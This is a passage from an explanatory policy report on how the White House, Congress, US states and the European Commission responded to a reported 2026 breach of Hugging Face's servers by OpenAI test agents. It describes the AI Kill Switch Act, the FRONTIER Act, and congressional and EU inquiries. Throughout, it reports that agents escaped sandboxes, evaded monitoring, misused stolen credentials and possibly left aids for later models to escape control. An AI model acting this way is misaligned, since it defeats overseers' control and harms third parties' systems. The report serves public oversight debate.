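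The appointment moved AI policy further towards the intelligence agencies. The June order had already given the NSA's director the decision on covered models, and Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. In August, Trahan had objected to this shift.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

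The leaders divided up the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Stan (2026) explained in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

That week, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". OpenAI was an obvious target because it had delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The leaders did not announce a deadline for reporting or a penalty for missing it.

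Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### What Cantwell and Rounds asked for

Two days before that first meeting, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They asked for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on that committee, and Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

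They wanted the Commerce Department's AI centre, which by then had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", to write safety and security standards faster and to have enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the centre, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified private testers would add to that work.

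This was close to what OpenAI had requested in August and quite different from a classified process under the NSA. The senators also focused more on misbehaving models than the June order had. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. That figure probably includes many minor events. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by October 16.

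### The December deadlines

By early December, the administration had neither announced changes to the August framework nor published it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described the administration's approach as licensing in all but name, and wrote that a new Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise it. Officially, however, companies still do not need permission. No public case has tested that position since August, because no developer is known to have refused a review or released a model against the government's wishes.

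The accord became more specific on December 3, when the task force met the six signatories and they agreed to dates for their promises. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It is to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

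The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This wording describes the Hugging Face breach much better than anything in the June order's testing provisions. It also applies to Nvidia, whose models had not appeared in the summer's disclosures.

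But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the companies did not agree on a date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before anyone had inspected its controls. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the last of the companies' deadlines.

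## How did Congress, the states and foreign governments respond to the breach?

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system, and the other would require the largest developers to submit to outside audits. Neither had become law by late November. Meanwhile, lawmakers and state attorneys general pressed OpenAI for records and answers, a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation, and the European Commission also began asking questions.

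### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the breach when they announced their bill, but the posted text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a covered system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

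In a "loss-of-control scenario", such a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lieu and Moran's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, undermining a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Loss of control is one of four grounds on which the government could issue an emergency order. The other three are that a system sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down, that it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and that its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

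The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would decide whether one of these incidents had occurred. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence in making that decision. The Secretary could then order anything from the suspension of a few accounts to a complete shutdown, as long as the response was proportionate. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

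Probably none of this would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because all four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* noted that the breach might therefore not qualify for a shutdown order. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment". But the bill does not define "structured testing", so the argument could go either way.

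The rules on which systems count are a bigger problem. OpenAI never sold access to the research prototype, so the prototype would be exempt. It began selling GPT-5.6 Sol only in June 2026, so the bill, read literally, would also exempt Sol because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. That reading would exempt every new model in the year of its release, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment.

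Another objection was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called this "the catch." In June the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on disputed technical grounds, so a developer might reasonably fear a shutdown order that had little to do with safety.

Lieu drew the opposite lesson from the same episode and wanted the government to have "clear authority and process". In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), his office wrote that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic because it had nothing better.

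He has a point about process, because the bill would give companies a way to appeal and Congress would receive a report on every order. But the bill would not stop officials from using export controls again. They might even prefer export controls in a case like Anthropic's Fable 5, where the problem was a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, a human user chooses the forbidden goal, which fits poorly with a law about systems that pursue their own goals.

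The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argued that the switch would cause the disaster its sponsors feared. Suddenly shutting down a system that hospitals or power companies relied on could do harm. Lieu and Moran partly allowed for this. Homeland Security would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to have developers prepare milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to an earlier version.

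Supporters also argued that the bill would help the industry. Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expected companies with reliable controls to win customers from those without them. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is weaker evidence of support for this particular bill, because few people would tell a pollster they opposed such an ability.

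Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to get the bill "across the finish line this year", according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. If he fails, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will have the House majority and they elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

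### The audit bill

The other bill of July 23 came from three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It also began before the breach, as a draft they released in June. But Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican sponsor, cited the agents' escape as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

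The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by the computing power behind their models and by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group has its own duties plus those of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
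| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; have an annual outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

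OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top group.

The verifier would judge whether a developer's plan was good enough, and would need a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial stake in the company, but would not need a licence. Reuters's report that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors is therefore only partly right.

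To pass, a developer would have to reduce the risks until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a devastating cyberattack, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

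The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, saw this flexibility as an advantage because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law and the government could draw on private specialists. An obvious weakness is that a company would choose its own verifier. The sponsors tried to limit this problem by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and by asking Congress's auditors to report on it every year.

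This bill fits the Hugging Face breach much better than the Kill Switch Act does. It covers models that a developer uses only internally, and it lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident with no exception for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets this to mean that a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its sandbox.

If that reading is right, the rule might have made a difference in July. OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand what they were looking at, but that might not have excused them, because the deadline starts when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

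Commerce might still have been unable to stop the test. The Secretary could suspend work on a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a few compromised servers fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. A final order could be renewed only on new findings. The Secretary would have to justify the restrictions at a hearing.

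The bill would also make these orders the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would partly address the complaints about how the administration treated Anthropic. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified his June letter by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A future secretary could cite the same danger and argue that the limit did not apply.

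#### State laws

The fiercest dispute over the audit bill was about state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. The Illinois law was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026).

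The sponsors replied that developers needed one clear set of rules instead of fifty. *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that they had also narrowed the clause after critics called the June version too broad. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. State attorneys general could also receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

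However, states could lose their audit rules months before any federal audit replaced them. The ban on state rules has no start date of its own, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would have up to a year before they had to publish their plans and hire an auditor, and the licensed verifiers would come even later.

Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, listed the new under secretary's many duties, several of them due within 180 days. But the bill sets up the post in a single definition and provides no general budget for it. Industry critics of the June draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors answered that only a handful of companies would face the heaviest requirements.

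The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. On November 19 Trahan changed her position on the most disputed point and published an outline that would make federal rules a floor, so states could keep stricter laws and would lose only weaker ones. A week later she had not released a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, who was drafting his own testing and auditing bill, also wanted a floor and said he would reject a federal ceiling.

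### The letters to Altman

The first letter came on July 31, the day after Altman's White House visit. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, signed the letter, and the committee's Democrats posted it. Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing but set no deadline. They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack and that safeguards on commercial models could hinder people defending their networks, as had happened to Hugging Face.

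Briefings of this kind usually take place in private, so OpenAI may have given one without announcing it.

*GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on August 3 that 15 Republican state attorneys general had warned Altman to preserve evidence about the breach. Officials use such warnings to ask a company to keep its records, not to answer questions, and often send them before deciding whether to sue. OpenAI had already locked away the research prototype's weights, so the more easily lost evidence was probably in the agents' logs and the messages staff exchanged when they decided to restart the tests.

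Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most detailed demand in an August 10 letter that 28 other House Democrats signed (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They wanted OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions by August 24.

Many of the members' questions were about dates and who had noticed what. Beyond the breach, they asked how many times in the past year an OpenAI model had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those cases the company had reported to anyone. They also asked whether any model had left notes or code to help later models escape control, and whether the model Altman had previewed at the White House was related to the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

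They also questioned a decision from February. According to the letter, OpenAI had released a model that it rated as high-risk for hacking, but left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own safety policy required. OpenAI had reasoned that the model could not act independently for long periods, but admitted that it lacked good tests for that ability. The members asked what OpenAI was doing to comply with its policy, now that agents had spent days attacking another company.

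OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, two days after Casar's deadline. The report covers much of what the members asked, including when the agents escaped, when staff found out and which warnings they missed. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model from the same family as Astra had misused stolen credentials, which is relevant to the question about the White House preview. But it did not release the logs or the agents' prompt, which the members had specifically requested.

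OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, which partly answers the members' question about the past year. The members had asked for totals, but these are individual examples. OpenAI may have told the members more in private.

### The Senate investigation

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation into how OpenAI had handled the breach. He focused more on the weeks before the attack than on the attack. In a letter to Altman, he wrote that the company "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and continued testing anyway, which he called "reckless", according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

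Hawley relied on the missed warnings that OpenAI described in its August report, from the message boards in May to the restart of the tests in July. Nobody disputes these events, but it is less clear who "knew", because OpenAI says the warnings did not reach the leaders who approved the restart. Hawley came close to accepting this when he wrote that they had restarted the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

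Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it reflects badly on the company, because it would mean that the people deciding whether to continue either did not receive a serious warning or did not understand it. An investigator with access to internal messages could establish which.

The main public result so far is the September 30 hearing on rogue agents, at which Altman declined to testify. As a subcommittee chairman in the majority party, Hawley had a better chance than Senator Mark Warner of obtaining a subpoena, but for that hearing he only invited Altman.

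### The talks in the Senate Commerce Committee

Senators from both parties on the Commerce Committee were also trying to agree on a federal AI law. OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks in mid-September, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the senators might let the industry police itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson favoured a "partnership" with AI companies.

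OpenAI's support was consistent with Altman's wish in July for a national standard that made the government's treatment of new models more predictable. Critics considered the proposal lenient and were understandably suspicious that its warmest supporter was a company that had just suffered an embarrassing failure, although OpenAI's support does not show that it wanted a weak law.

Two days later, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with their own minimum terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed the letter alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's frontier AI law, also signed.

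They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", and compulsory, independent audits of both the models companies release and those they use internally. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, so that Congress would not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The House audit bill, as introduced in July, would have met some of these demands by making audits compulsory and covering internal use. Companies would still have written their own safety plans, though the Commerce Department would have set minimum requirements. The bill did the opposite of what the groups wanted on state laws, but Trahan's November outline moved towards their position.

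Compromise on state laws is difficult because developers and safety groups want incompatible things. Developers value a national law mainly because it would replace the state ones. If it set only minimum standards, they would have to follow the federal rules and might still face stricter ones in California or Illinois. Safety groups feared that barring states from going further would lock in whatever Congress could agree on in 2026, while models were improving quickly. By early October the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled.

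### The European Commission's inquiries

Australia's government was mainly angry about a separate intrusion into its Medicare website. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. By then, both companies had disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems during tests.

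The Commission had stronger powers than the American lawmakers who had written to Altman. Since August 2 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

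Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Legislators included this exemption so that researchers could experiment without first complying with rules written for finished products. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to reach the internet.

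The Commission could answer that the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from their development, as well as from their sale and use. Its case would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release for two days when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, than for the research prototype, which never went on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could pursue OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, which the outside researchers estimate was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity, but not over the prototype, which was responsible for nearly all the rest.
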